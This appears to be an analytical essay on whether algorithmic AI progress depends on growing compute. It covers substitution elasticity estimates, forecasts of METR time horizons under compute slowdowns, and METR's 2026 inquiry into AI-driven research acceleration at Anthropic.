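The disputed part of the function F is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Substitution is easy when σ is above 1 and poor when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the laboratory needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

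There are reasonable arguments for and against the view that algorithmic progress needs growing compute. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so they need less compute. But someone eventually has to test an idea at large scale, which takes a lot of compute however good the researchers are.

### An example with easy and poor substitution

Suppose a laboratory's research compute, labour and effort all start at 1, and compute and labour have equal weight in F. Over three years, compute grows either 125-fold (5× a year) or 8-fold (2× a year). Labour grows either 4-fold, roughly what steady hiring might achieve, or 100-fold with help from AI. The table shows research effort after three years.

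| Growth in labour | Growth in compute | Effort with easy substitution (σ = 2) | Effort with poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 125× | 43 | 7.8 |
| 4× | 8× | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 100× | 125× | 112 | 111 |
| 100× | 8× | 41 | 15 |

When substitution is poor, the scarcer input largely determines the result. With ordinary hiring, that input is researchers, so slower compute growth cuts effort only from 7.8 to 5.3. With easy substitution, the laboratory had been using cheap compute in place of people, so it loses much more when compute growth slows. If AI makes labour plentiful, compute becomes the scarce input and the slowdown does more damage when substitution is poor, cutting effort by a factor of 7.5, compared with 2.7 when substitution is easy.

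It is hard to estimate σ from small changes in inputs. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, effort rises 1.46-fold with easy substitution and 1.33-fold with poor substitution, a difference that would be hard to detect in a real laboratory. If labour instead grows 100-fold, effort rises 30-fold with easy substitution but just under 2-fold with poor substitution.

### Estimating substitution from laboratory data

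Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. In their model, a laboratory that minimises its costs responds according to this equation, where H is the number of human researchers, w their pay and r the price of compute:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

If a laboratory uses 100 times as much compute per researcher when pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, a value at which labour and compute replace each other easily.

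They then tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to a huge one, so useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. The number of experiments a laboratory can run near the frontier is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions.

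The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier runs use five times as much compute, an experiment at frontier scale costs 2.5 times as much.

| What research needs | Price relative to pay | Share of research spending | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Fell | Rose | 2.58 |
| Experiments near frontier size | Rose | Rose | −0.10 |

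When a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on an input, it is probably using that input to replace something else if the price is falling, and probably can't do without it if the price is rising.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A constant ratio means the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in their data, although that number is the input they are trying to study. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation for the experiment version, so its very close fit is only weak evidence for it. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ,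 and the estimate changed completely.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and prices. The experiment version always gave a σ near or below zero. The raw-compute version usually gave a σ well above 1, but a different calculation of compute prices gave 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, and better algorithms let the laboratory run more copies of it. If σ is above 1, an explosion follows when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling set by compute, and only a φ above 1 could produce an explosion. They consider a φ above 1 implausible, because human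 researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Slower compute growth differs from a fixed stock of chips. If raw compute matters, slower growth directly reduces research effort. If the number of frontier-size experiments matters, the effect depends on the ratio of research compute to the compute of the largest run. A laboratory could run as many of these experiments as before if growth in both slowed together, and more if it kept its largest runs small. Anthropic may have benefited from this because its training runs are relatively small, although it hasn't published its research compute. Slower growth in training compute therefore does less harm to research if frontier-size experiments matter, which is also the assumption that makes an intelligence explosion look unlikely.

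### Forecasts that assume compute is the limit

A stronger link between compute and algorithms produces long delays. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that experiment compute, E, is the only input that limits the search for better methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

If β is above zero, improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. In the long run, algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, percentage improvements in algorithms shrink towards zero, no matter how many people or AI systems work on finding them.

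Whitfill and colleagues used this to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. If both trends were steady and the assumption about experiments is right, the time horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's growth rate would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14. Slowing compute growth from 5× to 2× a year, a slightly larger drop, would lengthen it to about 16 months.

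As a partial check, the team compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a recipe but differ in compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly straight lines with a shared slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon nearly three times as long. Most of these time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the team doesn't consider the check decisive.

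Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. These forecasts imply growth at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and slower growth after that. The team assumed that the 2029 to 2030 rate would continue after 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
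| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after it begins. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

The delays also grow if extra compute helps less as models get larger. When the team fitted a flattening curve instead of a straight line, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Toby Ord argues that the easy gains from RL will run out, which is one reason to take the flattening seriously, since time horizons depend heavily on RL.

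Adding human researchers to the model only slightly changes the forecast. The team tried a version with σ = 1, in which labour has about twice the weight of compute and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour contributes little despite its large weight because it grows so slowly. A laboratory also uses compute both to find methods and to train the final model, so compute contributes twice.

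AI could change this if it made research labour grow much faster. In the same version, with the same weights, effective labour would have to grow about 11× a year to fully offset a drop in compute growth from 5× to 2×. Labour would have to grow that much every year because improvements keep getting harder to find, and much of the added labour would be AI systems that need compute to run.

Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast stops applying if AI labour removes the compute limit. They assume in their formula that this won't happen, so the forecast shows how harmful a slowdown would be if experiments are the bottleneck, but it doesn't test whether they are. It also uses data from before the changes METR examined in 2026.

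### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to evidence on how much AI speeds up research. It conducted its inquiry at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a risk report that August, Anthropic had said its models had not yet sped up research enough to cross its own warning threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the small METR team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

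METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

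The estimate depends on which models are included and how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included later models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models from 2026, with training runs that ended between July and October.

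These unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The later internal models don't fit that account. But outsiders can't test them, and a handful of models trained over a few months may not represent a long-run rate.

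METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. OpenAI attributes less of its own 2026 gains to AI.

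Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### How large a speed-up in labour would be needed

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the inquiry or see the unredacted report.

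Overall progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each supplied half of it before the acceleration, and compute growth hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because compute still supplies the same amount. If methods had supplied two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

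Methods in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the effort takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier methods sooner, which makes new ones harder to find. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that, after several months of faster progress, a laboratory would need about ten times the labour. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, which is more valuable than a team ten times as large.

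Employees who answered informal Slack polls said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Cotra's estimate could also change a lot under different assumptions.

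In the example above with σ = 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort while compute stayed the same. If AI labour really made methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast at Anthropic, then labour substituted for compute more easily than in that example, or labour had more weight than compute, or Anthropic also had more compute for experiments. METR's confidence about compute applies to training compute, so it doesn't rule out a rise in the compute that Anthropic used for experiments and for running its AI assistants.

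### How solid the evidence is

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This matters most for the 80% figure, because outsiders can see the rise in test scores but not most of METR's reasons for attributing it to AI. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

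The AECI may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on these could be faster than on the loosely defined problems that take up much of a researcher's time. The gap Ramez Naam found between the public index and OpenAI's internal data is a good reason not to read a doubling in AECI growth as a doubling in the growth of practical research ability. But an index can overstate the level of an ability and still measure its growth rate correctly, so the gap doesn't rule out a speedup in progress at Anthropic.

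METR also thinks the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. This has some support from Anthropic's pretraining loss, which stayed flat from June 2024 until at least February 2025. A low baseline would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. If the true long-run rate were 1.3 times the one METR used, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would really be about 1.5.

METR notes that its estimate of the speed-up could also prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, including a private version, and KSL reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's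 early warning threshold.

METR's findings also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

### What the inquiry implies about slower compute growth

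METR studied a laboratory whose compute was still growing. Even if all of METR's numbers are right, showing that compute growth didn't speed up doesn't establish that progress would continue if that growth slowed down.

In Cotra's example, methods and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and methods now improve three times as fast. Total progress is therefore twice as fast, and methods supply three quarters of it. If compute growth then halves but methods keep improving at their new rate, total progress slows by only an eighth. If methods instead improve in proportion to the growth in experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, total progress slows by half. METR would have observed the same acceleration before the slowdown in both cases.

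METR's review of bottlenecks is more relevant. METR found no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the conclusion. Anthropic presumably planned to add chips during those months, so a finding that it wouldn't run short of compute wouldn't apply to a lab that had to stop expanding.

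Anthropic's relatively small training runs also don't settle whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute, because a company that limits its largest runs can still give more compute to experiments and AI assistants. That would help it cope with slower growth in training compute, but not with slower growth in its total compute.

### Feedback and its limits

Some people expect AI's help with research to compound, since each better model speeds up work on the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. The dispute is over the extrapolation's assumption that nothing else becomes scarce.

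*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) separates two kinds of feedback. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find the next improvement, and they also make AI systems more capable of contributing to research. Whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of the two effects. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become twice as good. To keep up the same percentage growth, its next year of research has to add twice as much as before in absolute terms. If it adds only 1.6 times as much, percentage growth falls by a fifth, even though AI has made the research more productive. If it adds 2.5 times as much, percentage growth rises by a quarter and progress accelerates.

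Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough for runaway progress. METR's finding doesn't directly contradict this, because AI help can double the rate of progress once, after which the rate stays steady. A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell a one-time increase from the start of a longer acceleration.

The paper also explains how the second kind of feedback can weaken:

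| Scarce input | Effect on research |
|---|---|
| Human labour | AI helps with some parts of the work, and the rest holds it up |
| Experiment compute | Ideas arrive faster than the laboratory can test them |
| Inference compute | The laboratory can't run enough copies of its best models |
| Training compute | Better algorithms lead to more capable models more slowly |

Slower growth in total compute would affect three of these inputs at once. A laboratory could give one of them more chips only by taking chips from the others.

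Human labour may be a looser limit than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how far research capacity can rise if AI handles a share α of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and compute is unlimited. With poor substitution, the ceiling is the human workforce L divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible research capacity |
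|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times the human workforce |
| 80% | 25 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 95% | 400 times |

People can move to the tasks that AI can't do, so the maximum gain in capacity rises steeply as AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks. On these assumptions, a tenfold gain is impossible until AI can do at least 68% of them. A laboratory that reached 90% could increase its capacity a great deal before people became the limit. It would then depend much more on compute, which this calculation doesn't count as a limit.

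Anthropic may soon publish more evidence, as McCandlish promised on 5 November that it would release its own analysis in the coming weeks. Cotra quotes the company's stock market listing filing as saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She thinks Anthropic has already met it. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was listing a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to AI that can build itself.

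An analysis of progress made while compute was growing rapidly couldn't measure the effect of a slowdown. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate how well labour replaces compute. A laboratory could run such a trial by giving similar research teams the same AI assistants but different compute budgets, then comparing the compute multipliers they found. If teams with half the compute found nearly as many gains, and those gains persisted in larger models, slower compute growth would threaten algorithmic progress much less.
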